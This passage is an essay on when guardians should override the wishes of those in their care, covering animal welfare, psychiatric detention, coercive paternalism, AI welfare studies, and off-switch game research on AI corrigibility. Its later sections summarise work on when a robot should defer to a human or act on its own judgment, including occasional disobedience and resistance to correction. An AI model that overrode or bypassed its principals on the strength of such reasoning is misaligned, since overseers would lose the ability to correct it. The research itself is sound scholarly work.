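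In 2019 Packer and colleagues reported a survey of 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs. About a fifth of the dogs had needed surgery for a problem connected with their body shape, but 71% of owners thought their dog was in very good health or the best health possible. Only 7% thought their dog was less healthy than average for its breed. Owners of healthier dogs may have been more willing to respond, but this is unlikely to explain all of the imbalance.

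Pug owners are a difficult case for Mill's reasoning, which favours guardians who know their wards well. Someone who has only lived with pugs may not know how a dog normally sounds, while a vet who has never met this pug can hear at once that something is wrong. The pug can't correct his owner either, because he has probably never breathed freely and has nothing to compare his breathing with. A preference test would not reveal the problem unless someone operated on him first.

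In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne (2025) showed people videos of a dog in pleasant situations, such as being offered a treat, and in unpleasant ones, such as facing a vacuum cleaner. They edited some of the videos so that the dog's reaction to one situation appeared alongside another. Viewers largely judged the dog's mood by the situation shown. If they saw a vacuum cleaner, they thought the dog was unhappy, even when he was reacting to something he liked.

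The experiments used only one dog, and most viewers had never met him. Relying on the situation is also reasonable, since most dogs do enjoy treats. Molinaro and Wynne did so themselves when they decided which of the original scenes were happy. But a guardian who relies on the situation will misread the animals that most need her attention. If a dog dreads his walk because another dog once attacked him on it, she sees the lead in her hand and mistakes his agitation for excitement.

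### Giving animals a say

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian writers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals are members of our communities and should help shape the terms on which they live with us, so people should not try to work out alone what is good for them. They draw on work about disability, including Francis and Silvers's account of how a helper can help someone form her own idea of a good life. A dog can't vote or argue, but he can show which route he wants to take, whom he trusts and when he has had enough. People who know him can learn these signals, offer him choices and change the arrangements in response.

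Donaldson and Kymlicka have since applied the idea to sanctuaries for rescued farm animals. Many sanctuaries sort animals by species and decide where and with whom they sleep. A sanctuary could instead let a goat who prefers the company of cows live with them. This is a sort of ongoing preference test that treats the goat as an individual and gives her repeated chances to correct her caretakers.

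A critic can reply that people still decide which options an animal gets and interpret what it chooses. A sanctuary hen can pick her roost, but she has no say in whether her keepers sterilise her or breed more birds like her, and it is hard to see how she could. Her keepers may also misread her choices, as the devoted helpers in facilitated communication were mistaken about what their clients were saying. Tests revealed that mistake by asking clients to name pictures their helpers couldn't see, but a hen can't name what she sees, so her keepers can't be tested this way.

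Every form of care involves interpretation, so this reply is not a reason to ignore animals' signals. A keeper who watches for objections will catch some mistakes that would otherwise last for years. More seriously, an animal can object only to what it notices, so the pug won't complain about his airway. Most dogs also object strongly to the vet, even when the treatment helps them. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that people must protect animals from dangers they don't understand, such as traffic, and in those cases the guardian must again rely on her own judgment.

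### What it is like to be the ward

*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, is the classic statement of how little we can know about other minds from the inside. Nagel notes that most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes, a sense unlike any of ours. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But she can draw only on her own experience, so she learns what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

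Nagel used bats to discuss whether science can explain consciousness, and his conclusion still allows carers to know a good deal about what is good for them. He thought we could reasonably believe that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, even if we can't conceive of exactly how these feel to them. A vet can set a bat's broken wing on that basis. A researcher can likewise discover that a hen wants litter, and how badly, without any idea of what a dust bath feels like. Guardians mostly need to know how good or bad something is for those they protect, and they can often learn this from behaviour.

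People have more trouble with things they wouldn't think to ask about. A carer might keep a bat in a room that seems quiet to her but is full of high-pitched noise from the lights. In his address, Brambell described how the smell alone of a strange male from another strain can end a recently mated mouse's pregnancy. A keeper who moved the cages might notice only that the mouse had no young. Brambell thought people were especially ignorant about what smells mean to animals, and a preference test can't fill that gap until somebody suspects that smell matters and includes it.

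Nagel's argument also implies that one creature's suffering is hard to compare with another's. A researcher can find out whether a hen would give up food for a nest, but no animal can choose between a hen's life and a bat's, so no test can show whether the same money would help the hen or the bat more.

### When the guardian understands far more than the ward

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks whether people could usefully instruct an AI system far more intelligent than they are. Such a system would have options that no human could think of, so he can't give direct examples of them. Instead, he imagines humans who are devoted to ants and try to do what the ants themselves would want. He tells their story through invented memoirs, each by a human who serves the ants under different rules.

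In the first scenario, humans only do things an ant could in some sense appreciate, such as building bridges for the colonies and spearing anteaters. When a disease kills the ants, the humans can't help because they have no theory of infection. In later scenarios, humans are free to study and soon identify a fungus as the cause. Under one set of rules, they may only pass on information, and they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain a disease. Under another, they may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony and let the rest die, because an antifungal drug is too far beyond what an ant could understand.

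Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. Their motive is wrong, and knowing more about ants would not correct it. In another, the humans spread across the galaxy to protect everything the ants now care about. Because they treat the anthill as sacred, they can never find out whether the ants would have liked to come along in slightly modified anthills.

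In the last memoir, which is the most relevant to guardians, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided, with some controversy among its members, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. The members observe the ants and interpret them according to rival theories, and the ants can't settle which interpretation is right.

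Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want if they understood space travel. An ant that understood it would have to be so different that it would hardly be an ant, and its wishes may have no bearing on real ants. A daughter who guesses wrongly about whether her father would want a ventilator has missed a fact about him, or at least about what he would have said. If Conitzer is right, the Council has no such fact to find, so substituted judgment fails here for a more basic reason than it does in a hospital.

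The Council could give up on the ants' wishes and try to maximize their pleasure and minimize their pain. Conitzer objects that it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants. That is true, but guardians of infants routinely do the same. A baby has no opinion about vaccines, and nobody can say what she would think if she understood immunology, because she would then no longer be a baby. Her parents vaccinate her because measles would be bad for her on any theory of well-being.

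The humans with the antifungal drug are in a similar position. If ants can be harmed, dying of a fungus harms them, and the humans don't need a theory of ants' hypothetical preferences to know it. Conitzer's doubt is much stronger when applied to near-light-speed travel, which has no connection with anything in an ant's life. A guardian who understands far more than the ward can therefore be fairly confident about preventing plain harms, but should be much less confident about improvements the ward could never have wanted. Even a correct decision, though, would not settle Conitzer's question, which is whether the weaker party could keep some control over its future.

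### AI systems as possible wards

A few philosophers and computer scientists ask whether humans might misunderstand the interests of AI systems in their care. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have interests by about 2035, because they may be conscious or capable of sophisticated agency. People could harm such systems by treating them as objects, or could waste care on systems that feel nothing, at the expense of people and animals. With animals, Long and colleagues think the first mistake is usually far worse, so it makes sense to err on the side of concern. With AI, they think either mistake could do grave harm, so neither is clearly the safer one to risk. They take no position on what would be good or bad for an AI system, which is what a guardian would most need to know.

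Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, studied what language models prefer, using methods adapted from animal research. They gave three of Anthropic's Claude models a text-based environment with four rooms of letters to read. One room held letters on subjects the model had named when asked what it would like to discuss. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. In some sessions, entering the room of chosen subjects cost ten times as much as entering the room of criticism. In others, the room of criticism paid ten times as much. The table gives the average number of letters that two of the models read per session in these two rooms.

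| | No prices: chosen subjects / criticism | Chosen subjects cost more | Criticism pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |

Opus 4 mostly kept to the subjects it had named, regardless of the rewards. Sonnet 4 switched to criticism when that earned coins, and Sonnet 3.7 showed no clear favourite until rewards were available. Nobody had told the models what the coins were worth, so it is hard to say what giving up a subject for coins reveals. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured welfare. They also point out that if a company trains a model to deny having feelings, its denials are no evidence that it has none. The same would apply to a model trained to say it was suffering. This problem does not arise with hens, because nobody has trained them to make claims about their welfare.

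Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, gives a stronger reason for scepticism. Hung asked eight models about fifteen outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, using five question formats. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers to be included in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation between models' preferences depended on the format. In simulated data where the format made no difference, that share rarely exceeded 36.5%. Similarly, a hen might choose litter when she walks down a corridor to reach it, but wire when she has to push a door. Hung's figure covers only differences between models, so it leaves open whether all the models share some preferences.

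This matters in practice because, as Hung notes, Anthropic has promised to interview its models before retiring them and has let some of them end distressing conversations. Letting a model end conversations depends less on judging its preferences correctly, since a model that doesn't need the option can ignore it.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, think better measurement is possible. They would say a model has a state such as frustration only if several measures agreed and the state predicted what the model did in other settings. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3's answers, several signs of frustration increased and the model broke rules more often. They leave open whether any of this matters morally. A guardian would have to know whether such a state is good or bad for the system, since a state can change what a system does without being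 either.

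## When has protection against a person's wishes turned out right?

A carer can safely assume that most human adults want to stay alive and healthy, though she may have no idea what a bat would choose. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly builds her case for coercion on aims that nearly everyone shares. She imagines sitting next to a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would warn him, and if he didn't believe her, she would pull his arm away from his mouth. She can be confident this is good for him without knowing anything about his deeper values.

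Conly thinks many everyday choices work against what people themselves want. People want to be healthy but smoke, and want a comfortable old age but save too little. Telling them the facts often isn't enough, and smokers typically wish they had never started. Conly would therefore ban cigarettes, make people save more and limit how much they can borrow.

Conly's argument seriously challenges the strong claim that guardians should usually hold back. If she is right, a guardian who is poor at predicting what individuals want can still do them a lot of good. A daughter often can't predict whether her father would accept a ventilator, but she doesn't need such a personal prediction to know that he doesn't want lung cancer.

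Conly would allow coercion only if it met four conditions:

1. The activity really works against people's own long-term ends. Conly finds it incomprehensible that anyone enjoys collecting licence plates, but she doesn't think this is a reason to stop them.
2. The coercion works. A ban on cupcakes would be pointless if people ate layer cake instead.
3. The benefits are greater than the costs, which include lost enjoyment and the unpleasantness of being forced.
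4. No other method, such as education or a tax, would do more good relative to its costs.

Conly's clearest example is New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants, which began in 2008. These fats greatly increase the risk of heart disease. The city first spent a year asking restaurants to give them up, with no overall effect. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to under 2%. Cooks switched to other fats, and the food tasted as good and cost no more. When she wrote, it was too early to be sure of the effect on New Yorkers' hearts, but hardly anyone had lost something they cared about.

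Conly is less sure about sugary drinks. In 2010 the city asked the federal government to let it stop people from buying them with food stamps, which help poor households pay for groceries. She doubts the rule would work, since people could pay cash. She also drinks soda only when she feels sick, but she notices how much trouble other people take to get it and concludes that they would really miss it. So her third condition sometimes requires a guardian to know how much people care about something, the kind of knowledge her argument seemed to make unnecessary.

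*Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) makes this the main objection to Conly's book. Perfectionists think a government may promote an ideal of the good life that its citizens don't share. Conly rejects perfectionism and starts from people's own values, but the government might still impose what the paper calls an "alien weighting" of them. For example, a man might value both his health and the cigarette he smokes on his balcony every evening. A government that bans cigarettes has decided for him how much the cigarette is worth. The paper accepts that coercion may be justified when someone endangers his health only because of an error in his thinking. The man with the antifreeze clearly meets this test, but the smoker may not, since he might still smoke a little if he reasoned perfectly.

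The objection is strong, but Conly's argument survives it in cases where people lose almost nothing they value, such as antifreeze and trans fats. The objection has much more force in a case like T's, where the local authority wanted to keep her out of her own home for her safety. Conly is also defending laws rather than one person's power over another. She points out that everyone has the same weaknesses in reasoning, so these weaknesses don't entitle one group to rule another. A ban on trans fats also applies to the legislators who pass it, whereas a care home manager who locks the front door can still go out.

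### Enrolling workers in a pension

Sunstein prefers measures such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, which is a much gentler way to help people reach a goal they share. Some employers also raise workers' contributions every year unless the workers refuse. Early research found that automatic enrolment greatly increased the number of workers who saved, and many governments have adopted it.

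The long-run effect is smaller than those results suggested. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The estimated average gain in saving was 2.6% of income when based on workers' first year and the assumption that 85% would accept the automatic increases. It fell to 0.6% when the researchers followed workers for longer and accounted for withdrawals.

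Over time, workers who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions, which closed much of the gap. Many of the automatically enrolled workers refused the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 pension plans, only 43% of workers accepted the first increase. Job changes reduced the gain further, because many workers left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of their account balances as cash. Nine firms is a small sample, but Choi and colleagues cite much larger samples in which workers also often withdraw their savings when they change jobs.

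Conly could take this as a reason to make saving compulsory. But part of the effect disappeared because workers who were left alone caught up by themselves, so they needed less help than the early estimates implied. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a worker who empties her account when she changes jobs may still be short-sighted or may need the money for rent. Choi and colleagues measured how much people saved, not whether saving more made their lives better. A worker who doesn't want to save can at least refuse, which gives her employer some evidence of what she wants.

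### Asking patients afterwards

Doctors often justify committing people to psychiatric hospitals against their will by arguing that severe illness prevents patients from seeing that they need treatment. If so, many patients should recognize that need once they recover. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. It relies on retrospective endorsement, a person's later approval of an interference they opposed at the time.

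Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed voluntary and involuntary patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission, and again after they had gone home. Of the 64 who had first said they didn't need to be there, 33 had changed their minds, compared with only nine of the 198 who had first said they did. But some of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily. Among those who had been committed, 61% still thought they hadn't needed to be in hospital.

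*Patients’ views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2009) followed only patients whom English hospitals had detained. A year later, the patients rated the decision to detain them from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and any rating above 5 counted as approval. Researchers who used the same scale in eleven European countries found higher approval on average, ranging from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. Differences in patients' diagnoses and symptoms did not explain this variation.

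| Where | Interviewed after admission | Interviewed again | When | Thought admission had been right or necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US hospitals | 433 | 270 (62%) | About a month after discharge | 52% of the 64 who had first denied needing it |
| Eleven European countries | 2,326 | 1,613 (69%) | Three months after admission | 63% |
| 22 English hospitals | 778 | 396 (51%) | A year after admission | 40% |

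Many patients are missing from these figures. The English researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients but interviewed only half at the start and a quarter a year later. The true approval rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the missing patients disapproved of their admission, to about 85%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, and Priebe and colleagues suspect the true figure may be below 40%. By the end, 81 patients had refused the last interview and the researchers could not find another 77. Some may have refused because they were still angry about being locked up, and others because they had recovered and wanted to forget about it.

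Even with these gaps, the results make it hard to believe either that doctors who override patients are nearly always wrong or that nearly all patients come to agree with the decision.

The later review *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* covers eighteen studies, based mainly on patients' own accounts, and reports that patients often recognised afterwards that treatment had helped them. Another later review, *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, covers research up to 2025 and notes that earlier reviews found mostly negative experiences. Both findings can be true, because a patient may be glad of the medicine and still hate how the staff made him take it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed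 hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted.

### How far to trust a change of mind

Suppose a man refuses to go to hospital because he believes his neighbours have poisoned his food and bribed the doctors. A year after the doctors commit him, he agrees that he needed to go. The doctors may have understood his interests correctly. He never wanted to be starving and terrified, and he would have accepted help if he had not been deluded.

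But a patient may later approve of his treatment for other reasons. Treatment may have changed the values by which he judges the doctors. He may be grateful to a kind nurse, or more cheerful than he was. He may fear that the hospital will take him back if he complains. Gardner and colleagues suggest that some patients had half known they needed help but wouldn't admit it while people were pressuring them. A high approval rate may also be misleading because the patients who disagreed have dropped out.

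Gardner and colleagues tested whether better moods or a wish to please the interviewer explained their results. If so, patients should also have remembered their admission as fairer and less coercive. Instead, they described the coercion much as they had at the start and felt no better about it, so there was little sign of the gratitude that Stone's name for the theory suggests. This makes mood and politeness unlikely explanations, but it doesn't rule out a change in values. A patient whose values had changed could decide that he had needed hospital and still remember the police forcing him to go.

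Researchers could learn more by asking people, while they are well, what they would want others to do in their next crisis. If a woman says in advance that she would want to be admitted, refuses when she is ill, and approves afterwards, the latest treatment can't have created her view. It would also help to ask again years later, and to include people who have stopped taking their medicine. About half of the English patients interviewed after three months approved, compared with 40% after a year. Patients' views may well change over time, but fewer answered the second time, so the drop may only reflect which patients were still taking part.

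A comparison group of people whom doctors nearly committed but sent home would be even more useful. Researchers could ask them later whether that decision was right. If most of them approved too, people may just tend to accept whatever happened to them, as the Pennhurst families were satisfied first with the institution and then with the small homes. None of the studies in the table included such a group.

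Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asked nine Danish patients with schizophrenia how they would react to meeting someone in the state that their own hospital records described. The question could help separate what a patient thinks of the decision to hospitalize him from how he feels about having been subjected to it. A patient who would want a stranger in that state to get help, but still resents his own admission, may object mainly to how people treated him. Nine patients are too few to show how common this is, but a larger study could use the same question.

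A patient's reasons also matter. A patient who later says "I was wrong about the neighbours" gives much better evidence that the doctors understood him than one who says "I suppose they had to do something". The first patient refused treatment because of a false belief he now rejects, and the doctors never had to disagree with him about what makes life worth living.

Continued disapproval is also hard to interpret. Gardner and colleagues accept that some patients who never changed their minds may have been right and their doctors mistaken. A doctor may prefer to think that these patients still lack insight into their illness. In the South African study, patients with good insight were more likely to be pleased about their admission, but the questionnaire counted recognising a need for treatment as part of insight, so some of this link was built into the measure. A doctor who takes approval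 as proof that he was right and dismisses disapproval as a symptom can never discover that he was wrong. Outsiders make the same mistake when they dismiss a disabled person's happiness as an adaptive preference.

Even a patient's sincere approval afterward has limits as a justification for overriding his refusal. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argued that later consent doesn't cancel the earlier refusal. At most, it suggests that the doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight.

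### Harm from holding back

Studies of retrospective endorsement include only people whom someone decided to protect, so they leave out anyone who refused help, was left alone and came to harm. *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (Kendall and Wiener, 2026) describes one such case. In February 2026, police in Walnut Creek shot and killed Joaquin Pereyra during a mental health crisis. His mother, Annis Pereyra, believes he might have lived if the county had made him take an antipsychotic drug. Nobody can know whether she is right, but she had seen the drug work for him before.

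The county might have used California's Senate Bill 43, a 2023 law that makes it easier to place someone under a conservatorship, in which a court removes the person's right to refuse treatment, usually for a year. One ground for conservatorship is being "gravely disabled", which used to mean being unable to provide for one's own food, clothing or shelter because of severe mental illness or chronic alcoholism. The new law adds people who can't keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care, and people incapacitated by severe drug addiction. According to Disability Rights California's *SB 43 and CARE Court*, most counties chose to wait, but all of them had to apply the new definition by January 2026.

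Families who supported the law hoped it would finally get their relatives into treatment. Disability rights groups expected it to traumatise many people by medicating them against their will and taking away their right to decide. County officials and hospitals feared they would have far more patients than they could treat.

So far, neither the hopes nor the fears have come true on a large scale. Focal News' *California's Expanded Conservatorship Law Yields Modest Gains, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the total number of conservatorships rose by just 4% across 19 of the state's largest counties. In twelve of them, it rose by less than 5% or fell. Only three counties had used the law to place people under conservatorship solely because of drug addiction, six people in all. Emergency psychiatric holds, which last up to 72 hours, increased more in some places, including San Mateo County, where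 they rose by more than a quarter in the first six months. The Merced Focus reported that holds in San Francisco and San Luis Obispo, which adopted the law first, initially rose but levelled off within the year.

County officials blame part of this on how the law works. Someone held because of drug use can usually look after himself once the drugs wear off, so he no longer qualifies for a conservatorship. Some counties also improved their voluntary services around the same time, so more people accepted help without being forced. Before the law passed, opponents told KQED, in *A war of compassion*, that California was already short of hospital beds, treatment centres and housing, which a court order for treatment doesn't provide.

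The small increase doesn't show that the people left alone were better off. Some may be getting good voluntary care, while others may be going back and forth between hospital and the street. A patient whom the police bring in for three days and then release may lose his freedom and get very little treatment in return.

Forced treatment for addiction may itself be dangerous. Officials who doubt the new law cite research suggesting that people lose their tolerance for drugs during forced treatment and are more likely to overdose when they leave. The sociologist Alex Barnard, who has written a book about conservatorship in California, told ABA Journal that there is no statistical evidence that involuntary addiction treatment works, although he accepts that the problem is real. If these doubts are justified, an official who forces someone into treatment may share that person's wish to stay alive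 and still make their death more likely.

To compare the harm of acting with the harm of holding back, researchers would have to follow everyone a county considered for conservatorship, whether or not they were placed under one. They would need to count deaths, arrests and recoveries in both groups, and ask the survivors what they wished others had done. Interviews alone would leave out people who died, like Joaquin Pereyra.

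## How sure should a guardian be before overriding someone?

A county official considering forced treatment for someone can't know how it will turn out. She has to estimate how likely it is to help and how much the person might gain or lose. She can then use arithmetic to work out how sure she needs to be to override him, and when she would do better to let him decide, though arithmetic can't supply the estimates themselves.

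### The break-even point

Suppose an intervention does a ward B units of good if his guardian is right about it and H units of harm if she is wrong, while leaving him alone counts as zero. If p is the probability that she is right, the average value of intervening is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is above zero only if:

p > H ÷ (B + H)

If a mistaken override would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, the guardian has to be more than 50% sure. If the benefit of a correct override (B) is 10 and the harm of a mistaken one (H) is 20, she has to be more than two-thirds sure, because 20 ÷ (10 + 20) is two-thirds. She can be much less sure when a mistake would do very little harm. Conly's neighbour, for example, may be about to drink antifreeze. If she stops him and the bottle turns out to hold a sports drink, he loses only a moment's dignity. If saving him is worth 1,000 and the harm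 of wrongly grabbing his arm is 1, Conly should grab it even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the drink is antifreeze.

Suppose a son is considering moving his father into a care home. The move would do 10 units of good if it suits his father and 20 units of harm if it doesn't, and the son is 70% sure that it will suit him. Moving his father without asking would do 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit of good on average, so it is only just worth doing. Relatives are right about patients' treatment choices about 68% of the time. If guardians were right about a ward's good as often, acting on their own judgment with these stakes would do barely more good than harm.

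### Letting the ward refuse

The son could also propose the move and let his father decide. If his father always judges correctly, he will agree in the 70% of cases where the move would suit him, gaining 10, and refuse in the other 30%, losing nothing. Deferring to him is worth 7 on average (0.7 × 10). That is 6 more than acting at once, because his refusals prevent an average harm of 6 (0.3 × 20).

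A real father will sometimes misjudge whether a move would be good for him. Suppose he is wrong at the same rate, e, about good moves and bad ones. Missing the benefits of good moves he refuses lowers the average value of deferring to him by 7e, and suffering the harm of bad moves he accepts lowers it by 6e. Deferring to him is now worth 7 − 13e, which is still more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%.

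So the son should let his father decide even if his father is wrong nearly half the time, far more often than the son is. Under this arrangement, the move goes ahead only if both of them think it is a good idea. The father's refusals will prevent some good moves but also some bad ones, and here a bad move does twice as much harm as a good one does good.

The father has to be more reliable if his son is surer. The table uses the same stakes.

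| How sure the son is | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a father who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a machine would let its user turn it off, and reaches a more general result. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain how much good a particular action would do her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off.

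If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the other options, because she will allow the action only if it is good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad, even if it is very confident. But the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, because the human is less likely to have a mistake to correct.

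A guardian's reason to defer also weakens as the human's choices become less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it is very clear what the car should do and the child could hardly tell if something was wrong. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

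Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the boundary lies if the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. The robot should wait as long as:

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ (2β)

Here μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, σ is how uncertain it is about that value, and β is how erratic the human's choices are. If σ is 10 and β is 5, the robot should wait unless it expects the action to do more than 10 units of good or harm. Doubling β lowers that limit to 5, while doubling σ instead raises it to 40.

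The formula assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With β at 5, the human would approve an action worth 5 units about 73% of the time and one worth 20 units about 98% of the time. This assumption is reasonable for a healthy adult choosing a hotel, but much less so for a woman with dementia, who may choose her lunch sensibly and then walk into traffic.

### Asking without deferring

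In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows how easily the advantage of deferring can disappear. An AI assistant called Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. On average, the booking would be worth 45 if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. Rob should book without asking if the chance that Alice's answer will be misleading is more than about 1.2%. At the same level of confidence, the son should defer to his father unless his father's error rate is above 18%. The son's limit is higher because a bad care home would harm his father far more than a bad hotel would harm Alice.

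Neth also distinguishes deferring, which gives up the decision, from learning, where the guardian asks but can still go ahead whatever the answer. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average if the person updates her beliefs correctly and picks the option with the best expected result. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever it uses no time or resources, even when deferring is not.

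But asking may change nothing. Suppose the son is 95% sure about the care home and his father errs 20% of the time. If his father refuses, the son should still be about 83% sure, well above two-thirds, so he will move his father anyway. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that a machine would listen to us if it might then ignore what we tell it. A guardian can check whether she is really consulting her ward by asking herself beforehand whether any answer would change her mind.

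Sometimes a guardian and ward each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits old or new computers, and only the user knows which kind she has. The wrong code does little harm on a new computer but crashes an old one. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the old-style code without asking and asks only about the new-style code, the average payoff is 1.75, even though the user reasons perfectly.

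The problem disappears if either the guardian or the one they protect can tell the other everything relevant, because whoever then knows more can decide. A nurse can explain a drug's side effects to a patient and leave the choice to him, but a vet can't do this with a dog. The effect of partial explanations is less predictable. Garber and colleagues found cases in which limited communication made it best for the assistant to defer less.

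Asking also takes time and effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, which would make it almost useless. They point out that people judge long, complicated plans less reliably than simple actions. The father may not know whether he would like to live in a care home for the rest of his life, but he can probably say whether he would like to have lunch there on Thursday. The human in their model can reject a proposal without switching the robot off, so the robot can suggest something else. If the father refuses the care home, his son can offer a daily visit from a carer.

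Many wards have more than one guardian. Agrawal and colleagues show that machines that would each defer when working alone may not defer when working together, unless the combined effect of their actions is just the sum of the separate effects. Similarly, a daughter who would normally ask her father before booking a care home might stop asking once her brother has arranged to sell the house, because she is now much surer that their father needs somewhere to go.

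### When the guardian is too sure

These calculations use the guardian's own estimate of how likely she is to be right. Suppose she is 90% sure about the care home, but guardians who feel that sure are right only 60% of the time. Her ward errs 25% of the time. She calculates that acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 6.25, so she acts. At the true rate of 60%, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 2.5. Her overconfidence leads her to choose the harmful option and makes asking look pointless.

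*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a more specific kind of overconfidence, in a robot that learns what a human cares about from her orders. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the robot has an accurate model of her, it can serve her better by occasionally disobeying. But if its model leaves out something she cares about, it disobeys too often. If the model includes things that don't matter to her, it obeys more, which is usually a less dangerous mistake.

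Suppose a guardian considers only a resident's safety and hygiene. When he insists on going out in the rain, neither can explain his request, so she concludes that he is confused. If she had considered that he might love the smell of wet grass, she would have learned something about him from the request. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot can detect when its model of a person is missing something like this, because a good model should lead it to obey nearly all of the person's first orders. Likewise, a new carer who disagrees with most of what a resident asks for should suspect that she has missed something. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience while models of people remain unreliable.

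Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a machine should accept correction even if its programming contains errors, which the off-switch result doesn't guarantee. According to *New paper*, a summary by the research institute MIRI, Carey would prefer a safeguard that depends on one small, well-tested part of the machine working correctly, rather than on all its beliefs being sound. A carer's equivalent might be a fixed rule to stop washing someone who is screaming unless there is an emergency. She can follow this rule even if she has completely misjudged how he feels about baths.

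### Decisions that can be undone

A guardian can act on weaker evidence if she can reverse the decision. Suppose the son is only 50% sure that the care home would suit his father. A permanent move would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20, or −5, so he should not arrange one. But suppose his father could try the home for a month and leave if he disliked it, reducing the harm of a mistake to 2. If the benefit of a successful move were still 10, the trial would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2, or 4. The son would need to be only about 17% sure (2 ÷ 12) to justify the trial.

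This works only if the son keeps his father's flat and can recognise a failed trial. A month may be too short, because people are often unhappy just after a move, and battery hens needed time before they preferred an outdoor run. A month may also be too long if his father becomes too discouraged to complain. The son should decide beforehand what would count as failure, or he may interpret anything his father does as settling in.

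Waiting can be valuable for the same reason. If a doctor's assessment next week would settle whether the care home is right, waiting for it is worth 7, compared with 1 for acting now at 70% certainty. The son should wait unless the delay would do more than 6 units of harm. Delay can sometimes do that much harm because its effects can also be irreversible, as when a baby with meningitis dies while her parents wait to be sure.

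### Pope's conditions

At 70% certainty, the basic formula would allow the son to move a father who could not be consulted. A much stricter standard comes from a philosophy dissertation by Pope (2002), *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, about people whose choices are largely their own. Pope would allow someone to override such a choice only if all of these conditions hold:

1. There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.
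2. The aim is to protect the person from significant harm, not just to benefit him.
3. He has little at stake in being free to do this particular thing, or his strong attachment to it is irrational.
4. No morally preferable alternative, such as persuasion, would work.
5. The intervention will very probably succeed.
6. It will prevent more harm than it causes.
7. It restricts him no more than necessary.

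Pope counts every unclear case as unjustified. One of his reasons is that the person overridden certainly loses some freedom and only might gain something in return. Another is that people have often used protection as a pretext for discrimination, for example to keep women out of the legal profession.

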